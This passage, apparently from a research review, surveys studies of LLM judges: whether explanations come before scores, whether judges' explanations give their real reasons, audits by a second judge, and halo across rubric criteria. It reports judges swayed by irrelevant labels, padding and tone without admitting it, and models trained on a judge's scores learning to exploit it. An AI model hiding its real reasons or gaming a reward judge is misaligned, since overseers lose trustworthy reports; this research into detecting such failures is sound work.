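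An explanation can make a probability-weighted score less accurate because it narrows the distribution over scores. Suppose an answer about ibuprofen ends with "check with someone who knows your medical history". A judge asked for a bare safety score may give 3 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each, for a mean of 3.5. If it first writes an explanation that begins "The answer sends the reader to a professional", nearly all the probability moves to 4, while one that begins "The answer only hints at professional advice" moves it to 3. The uncertainty is now in which opening the judge writes, so the score probabilities no longer show it.

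Wang and colleagues found that writing an explanation first narrowed the score distribution for both judges whose distributions they report. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench on a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of its distribution averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. After an explanation, the mean is therefore close to the most likely score, and using it instead makes little difference.

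Sampling several explanations and averaging their scores would recover some of the lost spread. Chiang and Lee did this, comparing the average of 20 explained scores per summary with the average of 20 scores given without explanations. Wang and colleagues compared the full score distribution with what remained of it after a single short explanation, made up of the model's most likely words. The two studies don't really contradict each other because they made different comparisons.

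Neither result applies directly to a rubric with several criteria, because the 2025 judges graded each response as a whole. The task format also matters, since explaining first mostly helped when the judge only had to name the better of two responses. Without an explanation, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

### Score first, explanation first or no explanation

The closest test of whether the verdict or the explanation should come first in a rubric comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained small models on judges' true/false verdicts on single criteria, repeating the training with all three formats. Putting the verdict before the explanation produced the best model in 12 of 16 settings. The other two formats were each best in three, with a tie counted for every format that shared it. If the format made no difference, each would be best in a little over five settings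 on average.

The overall count combines two judges with very different results. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the weaker judge, verdict-first was best in all eight settings, including one tie. With GPT-OSS-20B, it was best in four of eight, including one tie, which is not much better than chance. The size of the gain also varied. On one set of science questions, a model trained with the weaker judge scored 0.346 with verdict-first and 0.302 with explanation-first, but on one set of medical questions, the other model's scores differed by only 0.001.

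Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then give a verdict that fits it. Explanations are supposed to help by influencing the verdict, so a mistaken one would make the verdict worse. Giving the verdict first would prevent this.

The paper's data allow a partial test of this idea. A mistaken explanation can't influence a bare verdict or a verdict given before the explanation, so if anchoring were the main problem, the two should do about equally well and both should beat explanation-first. With the weaker judge, the bare verdict beat explanation-first in four of eight settings, lost in three and tied in one, while verdict-first beat the bare verdict in seven and tied in the eighth. Anchoring may well account for some of the difference on science questions, where most of the 0.044 gain also appeared with a bare verdict (0.340), but it can't explain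 why asking for an explanation after the verdict helps. The same puzzle appeared in 2023 with different models and a different task.

A second comparison gives a similarly mixed answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, had three models from Alibaba's Qwen family rate conversations from a production chatbot from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of human experts. The explanation was a single sentence. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

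| Judge | Explanation first | Score first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

Explaining first was the worst format for all three judges. Qwen2.5-14B fits the anchoring account almost perfectly, since it did equally well whether the explanation came after the score or was left out. Qwen3-Max, the strongest of the three, did hardly better with a bare score than when explaining first. It did best when it explained after scoring, too late for the reasoning to affect the score. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' view that weaker models invent justifications while stronger ones benefit from explicit reasoning.

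Qwen2.5-14B also collapsed less completely than its drop in alpha suggests. Its Pearson correlation fell only from 0.577 to 0.476 when the explanation came first. Unlike a correlation, alpha also falls when the scores are too high, too low or too close together. So the explanations seem to have disturbed the level or spread of the scores more than their order, and calibrating the scores on some human ratings might have partly corrected this.

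In the training study by Zhang and colleagues, judges were similarly more lenient when they gave the verdict before the explanation than when they explained first. They correctly accepted more of the criteria that a response met but correctly rejected fewer of those it missed. Verdict-first had the highest overall accuracy in five of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Explaining first may lead a judge to list what is missing and then fail the response because of that list, though nobody has examined the explanations for this. In seven of eight settings, explanations written after the verdict also supported it more often than those written before. This is weak evidence that they are faithful, since a judge can write a good argument for a verdict it reached in some other way.

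The case for verdict-first is somewhat weaker with a larger model. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was both the judge and the trained model, verdict-first did better than explanation-first on three of four test sets, by 0.001 to 0.009, but worse on the fourth, by 0.035.

Judges can be swayed by an assessment already in their context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested this by adding a random failing score to the prompt and presenting it as the result of an earlier round of grading. According to the paper, such scores compromise the independence of the new judgment. However, the score came from outside the judge, and the prompt included other details about the earlier round. Testing whether a judge's own explanation anchors it would require replacing the explanation with a better or worse one and seeing whether the score changes, which none of these studies did.

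### Criteria that need checking

The strongest recent evidence in favour of explaining first comes from yes/no criteria. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, collected 3,486 decisions on whether a response meets a specific requirement of its instructions, for example on format, length or tone. On a sample of these, they compared direct verdicts with verdicts that followed a written rationale. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge can't improve it just by becoming more lenient:

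| Judge | One criterion per call, verdict only | One criterion per call, rationale first | All criteria in one call, verdicts only | All criteria in one call, rationales first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.0% | 77.4% | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 63.4% | 70.4% |

The gains of 7 to 9 points are much larger than GPT-4o's overall gains from explanations in the 2025 study, which were at most 1.4 points on either benchmark. The difference in tasks is probably one reason. If a criterion requires exactly five bullet points of under 15 words each, the judge has to count, and it can base its verdict on the count it writes down. An overall score from 1 to 9 has no such intermediate result. The criteria here are also unusually difficult, because Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which four models agreed at the first attempt. An easier rubric might leave less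 room for improvement.

Two features of the study probably favour the rationale. First, the labels treated as correct came from language models that also wrote rationales. Where four of these models still disagreed, two others, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their rationales and chose the label. Mistakes common to models that write rationales could therefore count as correct, although human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160. Second, the study didn't test judges that give the verdict before the rationale. Given the results with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-Max, some of the gain might have come from merely asking for a rationale, whether before or after the verdict.

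*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether the response a judge scored higher also won when the judge compared the two directly. Removing the explanation generally reduced this consistency on easy items. On hard items, it often made weaker judges much less consistent, while a few of the best judges stayed the same or improved slightly. A judge can be consistently wrong, so consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people.

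### Judges with hidden reasoning

A reasoning model's score can depend on all of its hidden reasoning, even if its visible answer begins with the score. This largely removes the original reason for putting the visible explanation first. It may be why the order mattered so little for GPT-OSS-20B, which can reason in this way, though that model is also a better judge than the 3B model.

The effect of hidden reasoning on accuracy depends on the subject. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that compared the three formats, tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges. These models can answer with or without hidden reasoning, so the study could compare each model with itself. The judges chose the better of two responses on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety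 and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Judging by the individual cases, this may be because reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps but added nothing when one response was plainly better. It did harm when the judge expanded the scope of the question and gave weight to irrelevant points. With the ibuprofen answers, for example, the judge might mark answer B down for not discussing a drug that nobody had mentioned. A narrow criterion could limit this, but *Reasoning Is Not Free* tested only overall comparisons.

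This result may not apply to scores for single responses. In the 2025 study, a short explanation also helped Llama-3.1-8B choose between two responses to reasoning problems, raising its accuracy, using the mean, from 64.6% to 78.3%. When the same model scored each response to the same problems separately, the explanation lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2%.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, come closer to the procedure described here. They had current models score single criteria and compared 5,003 verdicts per judge with human ones, on material ranging from chemistry answers to essays by learners of English. Each judge returned a verdict and an explanation. The researchers then repeated the whole test with reasoning effort set to high:

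| Judge | Reasoning tokens, compared with the default | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.8 times | 0.0 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.0 times | +0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.2 times | −0.4 points |

Across the nine data sets, accuracy rose in 12 of 27 comparisons and fell in 15. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only one change remained significant, a gain of 2.5 points for Gemini on the learners' essays. The cost of running Gemini on the full test doubled, from about $21 to $43. Reasoning beyond the default level therefore added almost nothing to accuracy on these criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch ran no judge without reasoning, so the first few hundred tokens may still matter a great deal.

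The study also tested two models that give no written explanation. Jev, a commercial product, and Perplexity's Decider read a response and a rubric and return only a probability for each permitted answer. In 27 comparisons with the three LLM judges, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. Good criterion scores evidently don't require a written analysis. But developers built these two models for such decisions, so the results don't show how well Luna or Gemini would do without reasoning.

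The score distribution probably narrows for reasoning judges too, because hidden reasoning is also text that comes before the score and can determine it. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues tested only short visible explanations. If it is right, a reasoning judge's token probabilities would understate its uncertainty, and its developer would have to run it several times to find out how much the score varies with the reasoning.

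The advice about order is harder to apply to judges with hidden reasoning, because none of these studies varies the position of the visible explanation with that reasoning switched on and off in the same model. Higher accuracy on a fixed set of responses also doesn't guarantee a better training signal. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), rubrics made a judge without reasoning more accurate, but models trained on its scores still learned to exploit it. Anyone setting up a judge can compare the formats on a few hundred human-scored responses with little effort, and the Qwen2.5-14B result shows how much the choice can matter.

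## Whether the explanation gives the real reason for the score

People read a judge's explanation to find out why a response got its score, so the explanation has to name what actually produced the score. This holds whether or not writing the explanation made the score more accurate. In the ibuprofen example, the judge gave answer A a 2 for safety and wrote, "Gives the maximum dose with no advice to ask a professional." This is a sensible reason for a 2, but the text alone can't show that it was the judge's reason.

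An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. It *agrees with the score* if it supports that score over a higher or lower one. It is *faithful* if the features it names are the ones that produced the score. An explanation can have any two of these properties without the third, as in these invented safety scores:

| Explanation and score | What the judge is really doing | Plausible | Agrees | Faithful |
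|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No advice to ask a professional." **2** | Gives a 2 to every answer that mentions a maximum dose | yes | yes | no |
| "This answer is short." **4** | Rewards short answers | no | yes | yes |
| "Sends the reader to a pharmacist first." **1** | Rewards the advice, but takes 1 for the top mark | yes | no | yes |

A reader can assess the first two properties, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment. Someone could add "ask your pharmacist first" to answer A and have the judge score it again. If the score rises, the missing advice had lowered it. If the score stays at 2 and rises only when they remove the maximum dose from the answer, the missing advice had not affected it.

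A faithful explanation can also be false. *Judging the Justification* (2026) compares two explanations for correctly preferring the same response. One identified a conversion error in the rejected response. The other accepted the resulting figure, "about 5 minutes", as correct and justified the preference mainly by presentation. Both supported the verdict almost equally well by the paper's measure. The second explanation is wrong about the figure but may still be faithful, because a judge that missed the error could well have chosen on presentation.

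Until recently, researchers rarely tested whether judges' explanations were faithful. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses several studies of these explanations and notes that none examined faithfulness. Some assessed coherence or consistency instead.

### Labels that judges follow without mentioning them

Later experiments usually add irrelevant material to the prompt. If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention the added material, it has left out part of the real reason.

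In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added invented labels to pairs of responses, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels and asked the judges again. Six judges each compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention the dates either.

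Two judges sometimes mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B did so in 57% of its explanations of factual answers but only 5% of those of stories, although its choices shifted by about 30 points on both. An auditor who relied on the explanations would therefore have found the problem in the factual answers but largely missed it in the stories.

Mentions are an imperfect measure, though. When the labels gave the writer's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, yet its choices barely changed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint, and that a model may repeat a hint while relying on something else. Small differences in mention rates are therefore hard to interpret. But when changing only the date moved the choices by 71 points, an explanation that omits the date still leaves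 out a real reason for the choice.

All six judges are older models, and the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so the results may not carry over to judges that explain first.

### Five judges, the same summaries and different labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) also looks at what happens to the explanation when the verdict stays the same. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties.

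The judges saw the same pairs of summaries under five conditions. The first had no labels, and the second had labels the paper calls "true", which attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences from the document. The third condition swapped these labels, and the fourth replaced them with placebo badges that carried no information. In the fifth, the judges saw the swapped labels, gave a verdict and then saw the "true" ones. When a language model had written both summaries, the "true" label for summary 2 was wrong.

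Tapwal and colleagues call a judge *cue-invariant* if labels like these change neither its verdicts nor the measurable properties of its explanations. For verdicts, this means

P(verdict | texts, labels) = P(verdict | texts)

They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge that always chose the longer summary and praised its accuracy would pass the test, even though its explanation was unfaithful. A judge that favoured the language model's summary and gave the label as its reason would fail, even though its explanation was faithful.

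The simplest prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. This is how often each judge preferred summary 1, out of 1,000 pairs:

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

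The choices split almost evenly without labels, but every judge moved far from an even split when labels were added, so irrelevant text clearly affected the verdicts. The content of the labels can't be the whole explanation, though. A judge that favoured work attributed to a language model should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, but all five still preferred summary 1. The paper describes this result as negligible anchoring in one place and as strong anchoring in another. Any label at all may have pushed these judges towards summary 1, although the researchers say they randomized the order of the summaries. Alternatively, the data may contain an error.

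The main measure of label influence on verdicts is a fraction:

label anchoring = shift towards the favoured summary / total shift

The total includes shifts towards the other summary and towards ties. Because the measure is a fraction, a judge that changes 1 verdict in 100 and a judge that changes 50 can both get the maximum value of 1. The absolute shift, which the paper also reports, is easier to interpret.

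The test with corrected labels raises a similar problem. After being given the "true" labels, judges using the simple prompt changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Mistral-7B changed 76%, even though it had preferred summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs with swapped labels and in all 1,000 with "true" ones. Replacing one set of labels with the other therefore shouldn't have changed its verdicts. If both tests used the same pairs, the judge was probably reacting to the correction itself. Language models often abandon an answer when told they were misinformed.

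### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

To measure changes in the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues selected the cases in which the verdict with labels matched the verdict without them. They converted both explanations into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and calculated

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Identical texts have a distance of 0. The average distance was about 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge, which the paper interprets as substantial rewriting. If that is right, the judges kept their verdicts but gave new reasons for them, which would be strong evidence of rationalization.

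The number is hard to believe. By this formula, two unrelated texts would typically be about 0.5 apart, and a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be far closer. The published values may instead be the share of explanations that change by more than a set threshold, which the paper also defines. Other tests in the paper give distances between 0.08 and 0.28, which are much more believable.

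Even a correct distance between explanations would need a baseline, because models often reword an explanation after a trivial change to the prompt, and rewording doesn't make it unfaithful. A useful baseline would be the distance between two explanations written without labels, from prompts that differ only in a harmless phrase.

A second measure scores an explanation 1 if it is closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label, and 0.5 for a draw. Mistral-7B averaged about 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three models 0.10 or less. The paper treats the higher values as signs of label influence, but all are below 0.5, and it reports no value for explanations written without labels.

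### Padding, confident tone and lists of criteria

A developer can remove labels from a prompt, but the style of a response is part of what the judge has to read. Tapwal and colleagues therefore padded one summary with redundant text, and in a separate test rewrote it in a more assertive tone. They compared the simple prompt with one that listed four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) and with their own remedy, which makes the judge collect evidence first:

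| | Simple prompt | Prompt with criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that echo the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
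| Explanations that echo the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

The judge was more easily swayed with the criteria prompt than with the simple one. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a superficial preference, since it can count padding as completeness and an assertive tone as fluency. In absolute terms, the difference between the prompts is a few percentage points, and the ranges overlap. The difference looks much larger on the fractional measure, where the range for padding is 0.90 to 0.97 with criteria and 0.35 to 0.70 with the simple prompt.

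This result is weaker evidence about scoring with a rubric than it seems. The paper describes a format in which the judge scores each criterion and a weighted sum decides the ranking. But the prompt it prints contains only the names of the criteria, a question about which summary is better overall, and an instruction to give a verdict followed by two to four sentences of explanation, with no instruction to score each criterion. The experiment therefore shows that mentioning criteria didn't protect these judges from padding, but not whether explaining and scoring each criterion before choosing would have.

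### Collecting the evidence before scoring

The remedy, *Proof-Before-Preference*, does separate these steps:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion and quotes or cites the passages that support it. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now locked, which means the judge can't revise them.
3. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
4. The criterion scores, with equal weights by default, determine the verdict. The judge adds one sentence of justification that refers to the notes.

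For answer B on ibuprofen, the safety note could quote the sentence that refers the reader to a pharmacist. If the judge then gave answer B a 2, the score would conflict with its own note, which supports a higher one. Unlike RULERS, the remedy does not use a program to check the quotations.

Quotations work less well for omissions. The main fault of answer A is that it never mentions a pharmacist or doctor, so there is no passage to quote. The judge can only write that it found no mention of either, and the person checking has to read the whole answer.

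The remedy greatly reduced the effects of labels, padding and tone. The share of verdicts that changed fell from about 80% to 5–22%. With 1,000 pairs, that drop is far too large to be chance, even though the paper gives no confidence intervals and the runs weren't repeated. The cause is less clear. Judges using the remedy called most pairs ties, and labels could never change the verdict of a judge that always answers "tie". The human check shows that ties were usually the right answer here, but the experiment doesn't show whether judges using the remedy still find the better summary when there is one. The three formats also differ in several ways at once, so the benefit might come from the quotations, the extra steps or the lock.

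Locking does not guarantee faithful notes either. The printed template shows the judge the labels along with the summaries, so a label could influence which passages the judge quotes, and locking would then preserve that bias. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) makes the related observation that judges that reason in writing before their verdict have already committed themselves in the text by the time they reach it. Evidence-first scoring can therefore make the score follow from the explanation without showing why the judge wrote that explanation. Hiding the labels while the judge takes notes would remove one source of bias but would not address padding or tone.

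*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) explains verdicts without relying on the judge's own account. It has a model propose concepts that might explain a verdict, identifies the words that matter most, and verifies that the concepts have a causal effect on the decision. The resulting explanation lists concepts that support the verdict after "because" and those that count against it after "despite". This is closer to the experiment with the pharmacist's advice than any prompt that asks a judge to be careful.

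Researchers can also train judges to give better reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for reasons that match those of human raters, so a correct verdict with bad reasons gets little reward. This should make explanations more plausible and probably more accurate. It may not make them more faithful, because a judge could learn to list the reasons people give and still decide on other grounds.

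### Checking a judge with a second judge

For a developer with thousands of scores, a more practical option is to have another model check the suspicious ones. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on a benchmark of 233 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser. Qwen3.5-VL-Plus scored all or part of each of 4,096 runs, using a rubric for each task. Simple rules then flagged positive scores with weak evidence, for example when an agent had timed out or hadn't produced a required file. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each flagged score using the full record of the run, the rubric, and the first judge's score and explanation. If it found the evidence didn't support the score, the score became zero.

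The rules flagged 182 scores, and the second judge rejected 143 of them. In 86 of the rejected cases, the agent had kept repeating itself until it reached its length limit. In 26, the first judge had mistaken the reference answer in its own rubric for the agent's answer. For example, one agent had to find anomalies in a table and answered that there were none, but the first judge wrote that the agent had "correctly identified the two anomalies" and described them.

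That explanation was false, and the quickest way to discover this was to look at the agent's answer. Anyone who read only the explanation would have believed it, because it is specific and agrees with the score. It may even be faithful, since the judge apparently gave credit on the mistaken basis that the agent had found the anomalies. An audit like this one tests whether the evidence supports a score, but it can't establish whether the judge gave its real reason.

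Human experts also scored 100 of the runs. The average difference from their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.098 before the audit to 0.049 after it. The benefit for the whole benchmark was probably smaller, because the audit must have changed at least five of these 100 scores to reduce the average by 0.049, but it changed only 3.5 per 100 overall. The audit also checked for only one type of error. The second judge didn't review the 3,914 scores that the rules didn't flag, and it couldn't raise a score that was too low.

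The second judge might also be more independent if it didn't see the first judge's explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. An ordinary plausible explanation shifted their judgments about as much as a deliberately persuasive one, even though the image, question and answer stayed the same. The high rejection rate in OmniStepBench suggests that explanations did not easily sway Claude's judgments there, but Claude also had the full record of each run. The second judge could score the evidence alone before reading the explanation.

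### What explanations do for human reviewers

Explanations can show how a judge has understood a criterion. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of interpretations of what people had said. On one criterion, fidelity to the original, the judge gave low scores to some interpretations that people had rated highly. The reason given was often that the interpretation included information "not explicitly stated". The judge apparently required a literal match, while the human raters accepted reasonable inferences. It also gave top marks to some responses that repeated the topic and interpreted very little, which fits this reading. A developer who noticed the pattern could rewrite the criterion.

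It is much less clear whether an explanation helps someone notice that a particular score is wrong. In the closest experiments, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked people recruited online whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. Some had help from an AI rater whose output resembles the procedure described here. The rater split each sentence into claims, quoted evidence from the web, explained and judged each claim, and then rated the whole sentence. Different groups of about 70 people each saw different parts of this output.

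The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the AI rater was unsure, and the rater was right about only 60.5% of them. When the rater was right, people without help were correct 71% of the time, and people who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments were correct 86% of the time. When it was wrong, the same help made people significantly less accurate than without it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so this help did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

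Showing search results and quoted evidence without the AI rater's reasoning or judgments worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI rater had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Seeing only the overall judgment didn't significantly reduce accuracy on the wrongly judged sentences, but seeing it together with the reasoning did. Reasoning may therefore make a wrong judgment more persuasive, though comparing the two groups directly would give stronger evidence.

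Jain and colleagues also tried showing people two complete arguments for opposite ratings. This prevented the harm from wrong ratings but removed the benefit from correct ones, and the researchers suggest that people may have ignored the arguments. By a later round, the raters had become more skilled and, without help, judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% in the first round. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score made them significantly less accurate.

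The harm would matter less on an ordinary sample, because the AI rater was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, so people who agreed with it would usually be right too. But developers tend to send people the cases a judge is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 such items. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong.

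Trust seems to affect whether people check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI help, participants who trusted the system more used the underlying evidence less. The relationship was weak, with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Even a true reason may not be enough for readers who want to know what to change to get a better score. Suppose an answer needs at least a 4 for safety to pass, but it doesn't advise seeing a professional and it claims that ibuprofen is safe with any blood-pressure tablet. Either fault alone is enough to fail it. If the explanation mentions only the missing advice, the writer will add that advice and fail again.

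*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how well language models explain decisions made by fixed rules, such as those that determine who qualifies for public housing. Because the rules were fixed, the researcher could calculate exactly what would change each decision. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason for a refusal, 37% named nothing that would have reversed it. LLM judges passed nearly all the explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct. A strong judge was much better at finding the unhelpful ones when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Asking the explaining model to list every rule that caused the refusal also helped.

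The results from Google DeepMind support showing human reviewers the response and the quoted passages first, so that they can score the criterion before seeing the judge's score and reasoning. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision first.

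## How scores on different criteria affect one another

Each criterion in a rubric should provide separate information about an answer. In the ibuprofen example, answer A got 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity but 2 for safety. The 2 is the most useful score because it shows the one thing that needs fixing. If a favorable overall assessment of the answer had influenced the safety score, the judge might have given it a 4 instead. The four scores would then reflect little more than that overall assessment, even though they appeared to be separate.

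### Halo and real correlation

Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 in people who rated others on several qualities. The raters tended to think of each person as generally good or generally inferior, so their ratings of supposedly different qualities were closely correlated.

High correlations between criterion scores don't prove a halo effect, though, because even a perfect rater's scores would be correlated. Good responses tend to be good in several ways. For example, a writer who understands how ibuprofen affects blood pressure will probably get the facts right, cover the important points and explain them clearly.

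Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former management consultants score 210 reports by AI agents on five criteria. Correlations between pairs of criteria averaged about 0.60, ranging from 0.45 between data accuracy and format to 0.74 between data accuracy and correct execution of calculations and other operations. Real differences between the reports could produce this pattern, since a wrong calculation puts a wrong figure in the report, while a report full of invented figures can still have a neat layout. A halo effect could also have raised all the correlations, but the data can't show by how much because only one consultant scored each report.

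When several raters score each response, researchers can use *residual correlation*. A statistical model first estimates how good each response is overall, how strict each rater is and how hard each criterion is. It then uses these estimates to predict every criterion score. The residual is the rater's actual score minus the predicted score.

Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an answer 4 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, and the judge gives it 5 and 4. Both residuals are then +1. One such case means little, but if the judge's residuals for accuracy and clarity rise and fall together over hundreds of answers, something other than the general quality of the answers must connect them, possibly a halo effect.

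Scores on different criteria may also correlate for reasons other than halo. Two criteria, such as spelling and grammar, may be more closely related than general quality predicts, or the judge may have noticed a real strength that the other raters missed. Some psychologists have proposed that applied researchers stop using measures of halo, partly because real and illusory correlation are so hard to separate.

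### Halo in twelve essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used residual correlation to compare LLM judges with trained human raters. The 12 judges came from four providers and included several Claude, Nova and Llama models. Each judge normally scored every essay three times. The 2,377 student essays comprised 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated essay scoring.

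Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. On the Portuguese essays, a judge gave all five criterion scores in one call. A 100-token limit left no room for explanations, so the results may not apply to judges that explain their scores.

Each judge's raw scores on different criteria were correlated, with average correlations ranging from 0.48 to 0.79 depending on the judge. The residual correlations averaged only 0.26 across the judges, so much of the raw correlation came from real differences in the quality of the essays.

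The preregistered test compared these residual correlations with those of human raters on two sets of English essays. The judges' average had to exceed the humans' by more than 0.10 to count as greater halo, and it did so narrowly, by 0.116. But the judges and the humans had scored different essays in different languages, with different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed:

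| Comparison | LLM judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Same essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On the same essays, no judge had a higher residual correlation than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved. The matched check wasn't preregistered, and it might not have been run if the first comparison had given an unwelcome result.

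The same human raters had residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 in the first analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in the second, which is another reason for caution. The difference probably arises because the two analyses estimated essay quality from different sets of scores. The first used only the two human raters' scores, so each rater's general impression became part of the estimate and little of it remained in the residuals. The second included 11 judges and only two people. A person who liked an essay more than the judges did would have positive residuals on every trait, which looks like halo even if the person is right. The first comparison may therefore have been biased against the judges, and the second against the humans.

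The most useful result for someone building a judge is that scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the correlation between scores. This result doesn't depend on a comparison with people. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges rescore 125 of the Portuguese essays this way, and the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. It fell for five of the six judges. A separate call leaves out the judge's scores on other criteria but includes the whole essay, so poor spelling could still lower the score for argument. That may account for some of the remaining correlation.

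This test was small and exploratory. The Claude Sonnet and Opus models, which weren't part of it, had residual correlations of only 0.15 to 0.22 when they scored all the criteria together, so separate calls may help them less. Lower halo also doesn't guarantee more accurate scores, since a judge that gave random scores would have no halo.

### One rule at a time or 57 at once

Other criteria can also change how strictly a judge applies a rule, which is a different effect from halo. If a long rubric made a judge more lenient by the same amount on every criterion and every response, the correlations between its criterion scores would stay the same, but more responses would pass.

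In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this with 57 short rules based on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one of their 500 cases, an exhausted parent asks for a plain yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replies that melatonin is generally safe for short-term use, gives a typical dose and adds that it would "probably try it for a few weeks", but doesn't suggest asking a doctor.

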